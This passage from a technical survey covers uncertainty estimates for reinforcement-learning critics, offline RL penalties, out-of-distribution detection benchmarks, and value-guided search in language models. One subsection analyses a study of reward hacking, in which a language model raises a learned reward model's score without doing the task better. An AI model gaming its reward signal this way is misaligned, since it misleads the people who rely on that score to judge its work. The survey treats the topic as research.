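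The paper checked the uncertainty itself by comparing different actions in recorded states of a walking robot. The critics' estimates differed least for recorded actions, slightly more for those actions with a little noise added, and much more for very noisy or random actions. This is the desired pattern, but the test again covers only unseen actions in familiar states.

The results depend on the target used for the drawn actions. When Bai and colleagues tried the simpler rule of training every drawn action towards a value of zero, predictions for recorded actions also fell close to zero, because the network's output varies smoothly and the policy's actions are often near recorded ones. PBRL's target avoids this by penalising an action only as much as the critics disagree about it.

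But the target is then only as reliable as the critics' disagreement. If all the critics predict 20 for an untried action whose true value is 5, U is zero and the target is 20, so training on the sample reinforces the mistake. The target also doesn't create disagreement, since it subtracts the same amount from each critic's prediction, so it lowers values only where the critics already disagree.

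Bai and colleagues prove a guarantee for environments in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features. If the made-up samples have correct targets and cover every direction in feature space, then with high probability the error in the estimated targets is at most a suitable multiple of the uncertainty. Correct targets are impossible to obtain in practice, because they would require knowing what the untried action leads to. Sampling random states as well as random actions would guarantee the coverage, but Bai and colleagues found random states harder to generate and report that sampling actions alone covers the feature space well enough.

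The theory also implies that wrong targets can make the agent overconfident. When values are stored in a table, a made-up sample counts as a visit, so the uncertainty is roughly 1/√(N + M) after N real visits and M made-up ones. An untried action with 25 made-up samples gets an uncertainty of 0.2, the same as after 25 real attempts. That is correct if the targets are correct, but if they are guesses, the agent becomes as confident in them as it would be in real data.

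PBRL relies on generalisation to handle states missing from the dataset. *Dealing with the Unknown* penalises high values at those states, so that the policy leads the agent back to familiar ones.

*Improving monotonic optimization in heterogeneous multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same target outside offline learning, to train teams of agents. A team's best joint actions may never have occurred in the data, even if each agent has tried its own part. The paper applies PBRL's penalty to those combinations. In the largest of its simulated battles, the paper's method won 65% of the time and the next-best method 37%, but the paper's method also changes how the agents divide credit and share parameters.

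### Widening the predicted distribution

*RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) applies the idea to a car that learns to drive fast off-road. Unfamiliar actions are easy to generate because the car starts with a low speed limit, so any faster action is new. Each critic predicts a probability distribution over returns, divided into bins. Training narrows this distribution for actions within the current limit and widens it for actions the policy would choose without the limit. Width here means entropy, which is greatest when all bins are equally likely.

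The method then pools the critics' distributions and trains the policy to maximise the average of the worst outcomes, for example the worst 10%. If one critic puts all its probability on a return of 10 and another puts all of it on 0, the pooled mean is 5 but the worst 10% average 0, so disagreement makes the car drive more cautiously. The same objective sets the speed limit, which rises only while the critics predict, with little uncertainty, that actions near it are safe.

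Stachowicz and Levine counted rollovers during 250,000 steps of simulated driving, averaged over five runs. The baseline is soft actor-critic (SAC).

| Method | Rollovers, flat ground | Final speed, flat ground (m/s) | Rollovers, bumpy ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 287 | 5.87 | 363 |
| RACER | 69 | 6.81 | 100 |
| RACER without epistemic uncertainty | 122 | 6.10 | 165 |
| RACER without the changing speed limit | 108 | 6.92 | 152 |

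Handling epistemic uncertainty clearly reduced rollovers. However, the version without it dropped both the ensemble and the training on made-up, unfamiliar actions, so the comparison doesn't show how much that training contributed. On a real one-tenth-scale car, RACER had two failures in training, neither above 2 metres per second, and SAC had four, two of them above that speed, but these counts are too small to be strong evidence. RACER also ended up faster, at 3.32 metres per second against 2.92 for SAC.

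The target here is close to a fixed assumption about unfamiliar actions. If the bins run from 0 to 100 and are all equally likely, the worst 10% of returns average 5, whatever the action is. If the bins run from −100 to 100, that average is −90. The designer's choice of range therefore determines how dangerous an unfamiliar action looks. The method also needs a set of actions known to be safe, such as driving slowly, and Stachowicz and Levine acknowledge that not every task has one.

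### Altered simulators

A simulator can produce unfamiliar conditions that are physically possible. Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, start with data from a normal simulation and collect more after changing one property, such as the robot's mass. Their method, UARL, trains several critics on the normal data as usual. On the altered data, it adds a penalty for matching the TD target:

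exp(−(Qᵢ(s, a) − yᵢ)² / 2δ²), where yᵢ = r + γ · Qᵢ(s′, π(s′))

UARL aims to make the critics agree in normal conditions and disagree in altered ones. If they disagree too much on a few recordings from the real robot, UARL adds the altered data to the normal set, widens the simulator's range and trains again. It accepts the policy once the disagreement falls below a threshold based on familiar runs.

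In tests on a simulated four-legged robot, Danesh and colleagues increased the range of masses in stages, up to ten times the original. UARL's critics separated familiar masses from unfamiliar ones at every stage. EDAC, which trains its critics to have different slopes, separated them well after the first stage of retraining but rarely after the second. PBRL, which trains its critics on unseen actions, did not separate them. This suggests that such training doesn't teach an ensemble to recognise changed dynamics.

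UARL's success is somewhat surprising because its penalty is easy to avoid. With the paper's setting of δ = 0.01, the penalty is 1 when a critic matches its target exactly, but only about 0.01 when the critic is off by 0.03. The penalty also doesn't require critics to differ from one another. If two critics both predict 9 and both have a target of 10, the penalty is practically zero even though the critics agree. The method therefore still relies on different starting weights to make the critics' predictions differ.

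On a real four-legged robot, UARL first rejected a policy trained with up to 1 kg of added or removed mass. It approved the policy after further training with up to 3 kg and a similarly widened range of ground friction. The robot then walked on three surfaces and carried a 3 kg load without failing. Danesh and colleagues did not run the rejected policy on the robot, so these trials don't show that it would have failed. In simulation, they did run policies before approval, and returns rose over three rounds of training as disagreement fell. Both changes could be due to longer training on more varied data.

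The approach only covers changes that someone has thought to simulate. Danesh and colleagues vary one property at a time, and they need recordings that represent the real conditions. If the floor is dry in every recording, we can't use low disagreement to conclude anything about a wet floor.

### Useful and harmful actions

Lowering the value of every unfamiliar action also discourages actions that would have worked. *Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces DOSER, a method that aims to distinguish these actions from harmful ones. DOSER first trains two diffusion models, one on the dataset's actions and one on its states. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from data. To test an action, DOSER adds noise to it and measures how badly the action model restores it. If the error is above a threshold, DOSER classifies the action as unfamiliar.

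DOSER then uses a learned model of the environment to predict where the action leads. An unfamiliar action counts as harmful if the predicted next state is also unfamiliar, or is worth less than the state reached by the best familiar action. Training pulls the value of harmful actions towards the lowest possible return. Other unfamiliar actions get the target

η · (Q(s, a*) + V(s′) − V(s*))

where a* is the best familiar action, s* is the state it leads to, V is the value of a state and η is a scaling factor. Suppose a* has a value of 50 and leads to a state worth 48, while an unfamiliar action leads to a familiar state worth 52. With η = 1, the target for the unfamiliar action is 54. If it led to an unfamiliar state instead, and rewards could be as low as −1 with γ = 0.99, its target would be −100.

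On nine walking, running and hopping datasets, DOSER averaged 93.2 over four runs. A version that gave every unfamiliar action the same penalty averaged 91.6, and one that penalised only the harmful ones, with no bonus for the others, averaged 92.1. Separating harmful unfamiliar actions from the rest therefore helped only a little on average, and most of the performance came from detecting unfamiliar actions and penalising them. Narrow datasets needed a stricter threshold and a stronger penalty, while more varied ones did better with a looser threshold and a weaker penalty.

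The sorting rule compares the next states but not the immediate rewards, so an action that reaches a slightly better state can earn a bonus even if its immediate reward is very low. The rule also relies on the learned model to predict the results of actions absent from its training data. If the model wrongly predicts a familiar, valuable state, DOSER raises the value of an action it should have penalised. Wang and colleagues list dependence on the model's accuracy as a main limitation.

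Adding an uncertainty penalty to the model's output may not solve this. *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025) examines a method that generates steps with an ensemble of learned models, keeps the half on which the models disagree least, and lowers the rewards of those steps in proportion to the remaining disagreement. The penalty did not correct the models' tendency to underestimate rewards, and lowering a reward that is already too low makes it less accurate.

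## How is reliability on novel observations tested, and what do the tests show?

Researchers test uncertainty estimates on novel observations in two ways. Detection tests check whether the estimate is higher on novel inputs than on familiar ones, and calibration tests check whether its size matches the critic's error. An estimator can score perfectly on detection and still give estimates far above or below the critic's actual error.

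### Detection and calibration

The usual score for detection is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen novel input has a higher uncertainty estimate than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. A score below 0.5 means the estimate tends to be higher on familiar inputs.

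Suppose an estimator gives these standard deviations for four states:

| State | Estimated standard deviation | Critic's actual error |
|---|---|---|
| A (familiar) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B (familiar) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C (novel) | 0.3 | 6 |
| D (novel) | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Both novel states have higher estimates than both familiar ones, so the AUROC is 1. But in state C the error is 20 times the estimate. If the critic overestimates C's value by 6, a cautious agent that subtracts four estimated standard deviations lowers the value by 1.2 and still overestimates it by 4.8. Multiplying every estimate by 20 would correct the one for C and leave the AUROC at 1, but the other three would be far too high.

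If an estimator is calibrated and the critic's errors follow a normal distribution, about 95% of the errors lie within two estimated standard deviations of zero. Checking this requires running the policy repeatedly from each state and averaging the returns, as in the cartpole test of Diaz-Bone and colleagues, and many runs may be needed. If single returns have a standard deviation of 10, an average over 16 runs has a standard error of 2.5, which would hide most small errors. Testing whether an estimator detects novel inputs requires only a label for each input, familiar or novel, and most comparisons of methods have tested only detection.

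The labels can also reward the wrong behaviour, since a detection test would count justified confidence in the repainted corridor as a miss.

### Early tests of dropout and ensembles

Monte Carlo dropout is an alternative to an ensemble that requires less computation. It randomly switches off some of a network's units for each prediction, repeats the prediction several times and uses the variance of the results as the uncertainty. Suppose a predicted value of 10 comes entirely from one unit, and dropout switches that unit off 20% of the time. With the usual rescaling, the output is either 0 or 12.5, and the standard deviation is 5 however many times the agent has seen the state. A larger network can reduce this spread by sharing the prediction among many units, but nothing makes the spread depend on the amount of data. Concrete dropout, a variant, learns the dropout rate for each layer, so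 in principle its uncertainty can shrink during training.

Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared both kinds of dropout with bootstrapped critics, which had ten heads on shared layers. They trained agents to walk from the left half of a small grid to a goal in the right half, and compared uncertainty there with uncertainty in a mirrored grid. The bootstrapped heads disagreed more in the mirrored grid throughout training, and adding fixed prior functions increased the difference. With both kinds of dropout, uncertainty was sometimes higher in the familiar grid during training.

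This was a fairly easy test for the ensembles. As in Deep Sea, each position has its own input, so goals in the left half used untrained weights.

In a follow-up study, *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020) used shifts of increasing size. They moved the start and goal in the grid step by step, and moved the landing pad in LunarLander, a simple rocket-landing game, from the upper left of the screen towards the lower right. They flagged an input as novel if its uncertainty was more than one standard deviation above the average on the training data. If the uncertainties were normally distributed, this rule would also flag about 16% of familiar inputs.

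The methods were scored by F1, which combines the share of flagged inputs that are novel with the share of novel inputs that are flagged. Bootstrapped critics scored from 0.67 to 0.96 on the grid, and up to 0.90 on LunarLander with prior functions. Concrete dropout scored from 0.02 to 0.74 on the grid and from 0.28 to 0.48 on LunarLander, with no clear relation to the size of the shift. Weak results look better under F1 than under AUROC. If half the inputs are novel, a rule that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.67, so the bootstrapped critics' lowest grid score, from the smallest shift, may be no better than flagging everything.

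Sedlmeier and colleagues also compared uncertainty with the return the agent earned. With bootstrapped critics, uncertainty rose as returns fell. With concrete dropout, uncertainty dropped sharply between two grid settings even though the return also fell. This comparison is closer to a calibration test, but it doesn't measure the critic's error, because the critic may have correctly predicted a low return.

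### Changed physics and corrupted images

*Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) changes the physics of two balancing tasks, CartPole and Pendulum, and corrupts the images of the game Pong. It tests only changes that make the trained agent fail, so that methods are not penalised for low uncertainty when the agent can still do the task. Besides dropout and ensembles, it tests DropConnect, which switches off random weights instead of whole units.

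Their headline scores are the best of several trials. The averages over five trials, from the paper's appendix, are considerably lower:

| Change to CartPole | Method | Best AUROC | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole four times as long | Ensemble | 0.993 | 0.883 |
| Pole four times as long | DropConnect | 0.987 | 0.880 |
| Gravity eight times as strong | DropConnect | 0.992 | 0.824 |
| Gravity ten times as strong | Ensemble | 0.833 | 0.772 |
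| Force on the cart cut to a quarter | Dropout | 0.780 | 0.712 |

On average, ensembles and DropConnect detected the longer pole equally well, although the ensemble's results varied less between trials. Even though these changes are very large, many familiar states were still rated as more uncertain than novel ones. On Pendulum, every average score was between 0.57 and 0.69, and dropout scored slightly higher than the ensemble.

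On Pong, the ranking of methods depended on how the observations were corrupted. By best score, the ensemble was much better at detecting motion blur (0.91 against 0.71 for the same blur), while DropConnect was slightly better at detecting moderate noise. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro conclude that ensembles are best overall, which the results on CartPole and Pong support better than those on Pendulum.

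### Ensembles in on-policy agents

Bykovets and colleagues found ensembles much less reliable when they added uncertainty estimates to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used on-policy algorithm. Their tests used four simulated robots with altered physics and recordings of advanced levels that the agents had never reached in four Atari games. These recordings are more realistic novel inputs than images with added noise.

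The study compared Masksembles with dropout, DropConnect and ensembles. Masksembles applies a small, fixed set of masks to one network. Each mask switches off different units, which creates several partly overlapping networks. The table gives the AUROC of value uncertainty, measured as the standard deviation of the critics' predictions.

| Task | Masksembles | Dropout | DropConnect | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
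| HalfCheetah | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Ant | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| Walker2d | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Swimmer | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| Seaquest | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Berzerk | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Space Invaders | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.49 |

On Ant, a four-legged robot, ensemble uncertainty was higher for the familiar state in 83% of pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar state. An agent that asked for help when its uncertainty was high would therefore have asked mostly in familiar states. On the new Atari levels, the ensemble did little better than guessing at telling unfamiliar states from familiar ones.

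The ensembles also learned poor policies, which makes their scores hard to interpret. On HalfCheetah, the ensemble agent earned a reward of about 710, compared with 2,670 for Masksembles and 3,060 for an ordinary agent. Bykovets and colleagues suspect that training all the networks on shared experience conflicts with PPO's need for data from the current policy. They attribute the ensemble's score of 0.97 on Walker2d to a collapsed policy whose familiar states barely varied, which made any other state easy to recognise. Each agent also generated its own familiar states and, on the robot tasks, its own novel states, so the test differed somewhat between methods.

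The critic had no special advantage in this study. The researchers also measured how much each method's action predictions differed, and for Masksembles this signal and value uncertainty both averaged 0.77 over the eight tasks.

### Four requirements for a critic

Charpentier and colleagues set out four requirements, two for training and two for later use. They tested dropout, ensemble, deep kernel and evidential critics against these requirements on CartPole, LunarLander and Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a two-part pendulum.

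The deep kernel critic turns each state into features and compares them with learned reference points using a Gaussian process, a statistical method whose uncertainty grows with distance from known points. The evidential critic estimates how densely the training data cover a state's features and treats that density as a number of observations. It then averages its prediction, weighted by that number, with a prior that counts as one observation. If it predicts a value of 10 and the prior mean is 0, the combined prediction is 9.9 with 99 observations. With 0.01 observations, the combined prediction is about 0.1, and the uncertainty is close to the prior's.

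| Requirement | Dropout | Ensemble | Deep kernel | Evidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic uncertainty falls during training | No | No | No | Yes |
| Exploring by epistemic uncertainty beats exploring by aleatoric uncertainty | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Epistemic uncertainty is higher in very different environments | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Acting on epistemic uncertainty generalises better than acting on aleatoric uncertainty | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

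The deep kernel critic fails the two comparisons between kinds of uncertainty because it doesn't separate them. Passing those comparisons is weak evidence of a good estimate, since choosing actions by the randomness of their outcomes is a poor strategy anyway. Dropout and the ensemble pass them but fail to detect novel states.

The detection test replaced every observation with random numbers. In CartPole, these came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, which put most pole angles outside the range seen in an episode, because an episode ends when the pole tilts by more than 15 degrees (0.26 radians). A rule that checked only whether the angle exceeded this limit would flag about 79% of the random states. The test was therefore easy, and the failures of dropout and the ensemble are more informative than the fact that the deep kernel and evidential critics passed.

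Both successful critics also gave higher uncertainty for real states with added noise. All four critics did worst on disturbed actions. In CartPole, the disturbance changed how hard each push was, but the critic's input includes only the push's direction, so the critic can't detect the change until it leads to an unusual state. The theory behind the two successful critics guarantees high uncertainty only for extreme input states, so it doesn't cover this case. It also doesn't rule out feature collapse on ordinary inputs.

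The ensemble results conflict with those of Sedlmeier and colleagues, whose bootstrapped critics became less uncertain during training and detected novel states. The critics differed in architecture, training loss and use of data, and no experiment has isolated the cause of the conflict. Bykovets and colleagues found that ensembles could detect added noise well but often missed changed physics and new levels. Results from one agent's ensemble are therefore a poor guide to how an ensemble of critics will behave in another agent.

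### Comparing each episode with a clean twin

Uncertainty can change during an episode even when nothing is wrong. In the corridor, the correct standard deviation rises from 4.05 in the first room to 5 in the room with the lever. If researchers introduce a fault partway through an episode and compare scores before and after, they can mistake this normal change for detection of the fault.

As an extreme example, suppose a detector outputs the current step number, and a fault begins at step 167 of 500. Every score after the fault begins is higher than every score before it, so the AUROC is 1, even though the detector's output doesn't depend on the fault. A fairer test runs a second episode from the same random seed without the fault and compares scores from the same steps in both episodes. The step counter gives identical scores in both, so its AUROC is 0.5.

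The benchmark *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, July 2026) used this matched-time comparison. A detector that measures how quickly similar trajectories diverge had an AUROC of 0.90 in comparisons between steps within an episode, but only 0.54 against clean twins.

The benchmark tests eight detectors on nine kinds of fault in LunarLander, with a single trained policy. None of the detectors uses the critic. One measures disagreement within an ensemble, but its members predict the next state instead of the value. A probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM) had the highest average, 0.87. It draws several predictions of the next state from an ensemble of models and uses the smallest error as its score. Disagreement about the next state averaged 0.72, and the reconstruction error of an autoencoder averaged 0.71.

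The table gives the best detector for seven of the faults. A delay of 334 steps means the detector raised no alarm before the episode ended.

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Average steps until alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Statistics of recent observations | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Sudden shift in all observations | Density of familiar states | 0.997 | 0 |
| Stuck engine command | Density of familiar states | 0.919 | 45 |
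| Movements larger than normal | PEDM | 0.927 | 297 |
| The same change, growing gradually | PEDM | 0.869 | 326 |
| Delayed observations | PEDM | 0.697 | 323 |
| Larger movements only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 334 |

PEDM ranked faulty steps well but raised its alarms very late, because its alarm threshold was the highest score on a held-out set of clean steps. AUROC doesn't reflect this delay because it doesn't depend on a threshold. A lower threshold would bring earlier alarms but also more false ones.

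### Fifteen detectors in six environments

In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026), Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew extended the comparison to fifteen detectors and six environments, with ten separately trained policies per environment. They chose the severity of each fault before running any detector, so they couldn't pick severities that favoured a particular method.

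Their new detector, ACTI, learns one model that predicts the next state and another that predicts the previous state. It compares how well the two models fit each step, measures how far the result is from its usual level at that point in the episode, and averages that difference over the last 20 steps. The false-alarm column below gives the share of clean steps that a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of faulty steps.

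| Detector | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 12.8% |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 22.0% |
| Error of a single dynamics model | 0.911 | 24.0% |
| Disagreement about the next state | 0.864 | 34.5% |
| State autoencoder | 0.861 | 32.9% |
| Density of familiar states | 0.715 | 60.8% |

Even the best detector would flag about one clean step in eight at that threshold. The backward model appears unnecessary, since a version with only the forward model had a similar AUROC and raised alarms slightly sooner. Mittag and colleagues recommend the forward-only version.

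They also labelled the later part of completely clean episodes as faulty. Eight of the fifteen detectors, including ACTI and PEDM, appeared to detect the nonexistent fault. This is strong evidence that tests can exaggerate performance when they don't match observations by time. Adding the action to the models' inputs seemed to raise AUROC by 0.09 in an earlier pilot with one policy and no clean twins, but the gain was 0.01 in the full test.

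The averages cover only the four faults whose severity could be controlled in every environment. Three of these corrupt the observations directly, and the fourth is a stuck actuator. The averages exclude delayed observations and changes tied to one action, the hardest faults in the July benchmark, because their severity could not be controlled in four of the six environments. Performance on subtle changes in dynamics is therefore probably worse than the averages.

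### How would a critic compare?

The fifteen detectors don't use the critic either, so neither study shows where disagreement between critics would rank. Older studies can't show this either, because their tests were too different. Several used LunarLander, but the novel inputs were moved landing pads in one and random numbers in another, and neither used clean twins. The closest direct comparison is the earlier perturbed-action test, in which RND and an ensemble of critics did about equally well.

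Some differences follow from the information each score uses:

| Score | Inputs | Available before the agent acts? | Changes if only the rewards change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between critics | Observation and action | Yes | No |
| Reconstruction error of a state autoencoder | Observation | Yes | No |
| Error of a dynamics model | Observation, action and next observation | No | No |
| TD error | Observation, action, reward and next observation | No | Yes |

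An agent can compute the disagreement between critics for every action it is considering before it acts, and this disagreement can include uncertainty about later steps. A dynamics model's prediction error is available only after the agent has acted, which may be too late if the action was dangerous. But prediction error can reveal a broken motor even when each observation looks normal on its own, because the next observation doesn't follow from the last one in the usual way.

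A delayed observation is an ordinary observation from a few steps earlier, so a score computed from that observation alone can't detect the delay. In the November tests on LunarLander, the autoencoder scored 0.507, the density of familiar states 0.509 and disagreement about the next state 0.518, while the error of a single dynamics model scored 0.688. Disagreement between critics uses the same inputs as disagreement about the next state, so it would probably also do little better than guessing, even though the critic's prediction could be badly wrong because it would be based on the lander's earlier state.

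A real delay might be easier to detect than this test suggests. Mittag and colleagues altered the recordings after each flight, so the policy never acted on old observations. A policy acting on old observations might soon steer the lander into unfamiliar states, and the critics could then disagree.

When Mittag and colleagues changed only the rewards in the November study, the scores of all the detectors they tested stayed exactly the same, while the AUROC of a control detector that used rewards rose from 0.51 to 0.96 as the change grew. Such a change makes a trained critic's predictions wrong, but disagreement between critics would not reveal it because their inputs are the same as before. Their TD errors would reveal it, but the spread of those errors across critics would not, because the same reward enters each error and cancels out.

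A critic's uncertainty can also stay low when an observation is novel in ways unrelated to reward. This helps when someone repaints the corridor a robot drives through, a change that might make an autoencoder raise a needless alarm. But it is a problem if a person steps into the robot's path and the reward has never depended on people. The critic may still predict the reward correctly, so its low uncertainty would be justified, even though the operator would want the robot to stop.

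## What happens when an agent seeks out inputs where the estimate is wrong?

Detection benchmarks use novel inputs chosen before any estimator runs, whereas an agent chooses its own inputs based on how good they look under the critic's prediction and the uncertainty estimate combined. An action can look good because it is good, or because the critic overrates it and the uncertainty estimate is too small to correct for that. The more options the agent compares, the more likely it is that the best-looking one looks best because of such an error.

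### One bad estimate among a thousand

Suppose a cautious agent chooses among 1,000 actions by comparing their lower confidence bounds, defined here as the predicted value minus two estimated standard deviations. Every action has a true value of 10. For 999 of them, the critic predicts 10 with an estimated standard deviation of 1, so the bound is 8. For the last one, it predicts 14 with the same estimated standard deviation, so the bound is 12. The agent always chooses the last action, even though its true value of 10 is below its estimated lower bound.

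The agent loses nothing here because all the actions are equally good. If the last action were worth 0, the agent would lose 10 on every decision. A test on all 1,000 actions would still give excellent results, with an average error of 0.014 and 99.9% of errors within two estimated standard deviations. A test on 100 randomly chosen actions would miss the bad action nine times out of ten.

Selecting the action with the highest prediction also causes problems without any single gross error. Suppose the critic's errors on the 1,000 actions are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of exactly 1, as estimated. The highest prediction is then too high by 3.2 on average, compared with 1.5 for ten actions. Subtracting two standard deviations still leaves a bound 1.2 above the true value on average. If the errors on ten of the 1,000 actions are instead three times as large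 as estimated, the agent picks one of those ten about 78% of the time. Yet about 95.0% of errors over all the actions still lie within two estimated standard deviations, compared with 95.4% if every uncertainty estimate were correct.

Researchers therefore have to measure errors on the actions the agent selects, and repeat the test whenever the agent or its set of options changes. Selection has the same effect on offline methods that penalise disagreement between critics.

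### Searching for solutions to maths problems

Language models make it easy to vary the number of options. A model can write many complete solutions to a maths problem independently, which is called repeated sampling. It can also search step by step, writing several versions of the next step and continuing only from the partial solutions that a second model scores highest. This second model is often a value model, which predicts how likely a partial solution is to reach the right answer. A value model is a critic, although researchers train it on whether finished solutions are correct rather than by TD learning.

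Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared value-guided search with repeated sampling, using language models with seven billion parameters. They counted a problem as solved if at least one finished solution was correct. On MATH, a set of competition problems, value-guided search solved more problems when each method produced one finished solution. Repeated sampling overtook it at four solutions and led by about 20 percentage points at 32.

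The table shows how much value-guided search outperforms repeated sampling for DeepSeekMath, one of the models. MATH has five difficulty levels, and the researchers left one level out of training in two of the tests.

| Test problems | Lead with 1 solution | Lead with 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Level 4, included in training | +17.7 points | −19.3 points |
| Level 4, left out of training | +14.1 points | −25.8 points |
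| Level 5, included in training | +7.0 points | −23.9 points |
| Level 5, left out of training | +1.2 points | −32.8 points |

Search did worse on unfamiliar levels, which is consistent with the value model making larger errors there. But the model that generates the solutions wasn't trained on those levels either, so it may explain part of the difference.

Most failures came from the scoring. In 80% of DeepSeekMath's failed searches on MATH, there was at least one step where the search had one or more partial solutions that could still lead to the right answer and discarded them all. Generating more candidates per step while keeping the same number of them didn't help, and sometimes made results worse. This is the clearest sign of a selection effect. The comparison at 32 solutions is harder to interpret because solutions from one search share early steps and so vary less than independent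 ones, which would slow the search down even with a better value model.

Yu and colleagues also tried choosing partial solutions at random, somewhat favoring those with higher scores. In their most random setting, if scores lie between 0 and 1, the best candidate is at most 1.1 times as likely to survive as the worst. This nearly random choice kept a promising partial solution more often than taking the top scores did, by 6 points on MATH and 11 on the unfamiliar levels. They measured this at single steps, not over whole searches.

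### Value models with an uncertainty estimate

The same three researchers proposed a remedy in *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models* (2025). Their value model turns a partial solution into a list of features x, the last-layer output of a language model, and computes

v = x·b + x·(W + W₀)·ζ

The first term is the ordinary prediction. The second works much like the epinet described earlier. W₀ is a fixed random matrix, W is trainable, and ζ has ten random components. The spread of v across draws of ζ is the uncertainty estimate.

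During training, each of the ten components appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and both versions learn the same label y, which is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. If m is the ordinary prediction and d is what one component adds to it, the average loss is

½[(m + d − y)² + (m − d − y)²] = (m − y)² + d²

The label has no effect on d, so the uncertainty reflects only where the data are, as in the regression test of Fourier priors. The second term is linear in the features, so complete training on sufficiently varied data would make W cancel W₀ on all inputs, including new ones. In practice, the remaining uncertainty therefore depends partly on when training stops.

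To select candidates, the search draws one ζ, scores every candidate with it and keeps the highest-scoring one. It repeats this with new draws until it has enough different candidates. Suppose one candidate has a predicted value of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and another has 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the sampled values vary independently, the second scores higher in about one draw in six. If its standard deviation were also 0.05, it would score higher in about one in 430. A good partial solution can therefore be selected even when its predicted value is too low, but only if the model assigns it a large enough standard deviation.

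The table gives the percentage of problems solved on GSM8K, a set of simpler word problems, using the Mistral language model.

| Method | 1 solution | 8 solutions | 16 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 52.9 | 84.7 | 90.8 |
| Value-guided search | 75.4 | 84.0 | 85.8 |
| Search with uncertainty | 67.8 | 87.5 | 90.5 |

Using uncertainty in the search removed most of the loss at 16 solutions, but the search still only matched repeated sampling, which needs no value model. With a single solution, the uncertainty-aware search did worse than ordinary search because random draws sometimes reject the best candidate. Ranking candidates by their mean plus one standard deviation did worse than ignoring uncertainty. Yu and colleagues think this ranking gives too much priority to extremely uncertain candidates.

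Some of the gain may come from randomness alone. Their earlier study found that random selection helps without any uncertainty estimate, and the new one doesn't include that method as a baseline. They also acknowledge that their method does not address predictions that are confident but wrong, and that using uncertainty did not help on MATH, where the value models are poor.

### Reward hacking after conservative training

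Language models are also trained against learned reward models, which score a finished response. Raising that score without doing the task better is called reward hacking. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports more reward hacking from a model that starts close to familiar behaviour than from one that starts further away. The study's ensemble has three reward models and no critics, so the result bears on selection in general and not on value uncertainty.

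In one experiment, researchers first trained a language model on pairs of better and worse responses, using three strengths of a setting that keeps the model near its original behaviour. They then trained each version to raise the average score of three reward models and measured its accuracy on GSM8K. Their damage score adds up the amounts by which reward, relative to its starting value, exceeded accuracy, relative to its starting value. This score rose from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8 as the first stage became more conservative. The reward models' average disagreement rose from 1.80 to 2.09.

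This is weak evidence. Three results would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six, so the ordering can't be significant at the paper's 5% level. The results also have no error bars. The damage score looks unreliable too. For the least conservative version, the difference between reward and accuracy once fell to minus three million. A starting accuracy of zero would explain this, because the formula then divides by about 0.0000001 and turns a later accuracy of 36% into three million. Since the score counts only positive differences, this could make the least conservative version look safer than it was.

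The proposed explanation doesn't fit the measurements well either. Sahoo and colleagues argue that conservative training narrows the range of responses and pushes them outside the reward models' training data. But the measured variety was nearly the same in all three versions, and according to the paper's own derivation it should increase with conservatism. The responses also moved slightly closer to the training data even though disagreement rose, which shows that an ensemble can disagree more on inputs that look more familiar. Training didn't subtract this disagreement from the reward, so the study provides little evidence about whether such a penalty would have helped.

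### Robots that treat uncertainty as danger

A safety filter lets a robot follow any policy until an action looks dangerous, then replaces that action with a safer one. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, build one on a learned model that predicts what the robot's cameras will show, in compressed form. A margin ℓ(z) is negative if the compressed state z is a known failure. Leaving out discounting, the safety value of a state is

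V(z) = min( ℓ(z), max V(z′) )

where the maximum is over the robot's actions. V is negative if failure is unavoidable even with the safest actions. The maximum creates a selection effect, because one wrongly predicted escape is enough to make a state look safe. In one example, a simulated car drives into a forbidden area missing from the training data, and the model predicts that it will jump to a safe place.

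The remedy, UNISafe, trains five or ten networks to predict the next compressed state. Their disagreement u, from which a formula removes ordinary noise, measures how far to trust the prediction. UNISafe replaces the margin by

min( ℓ(z), κ · (ε − u) )

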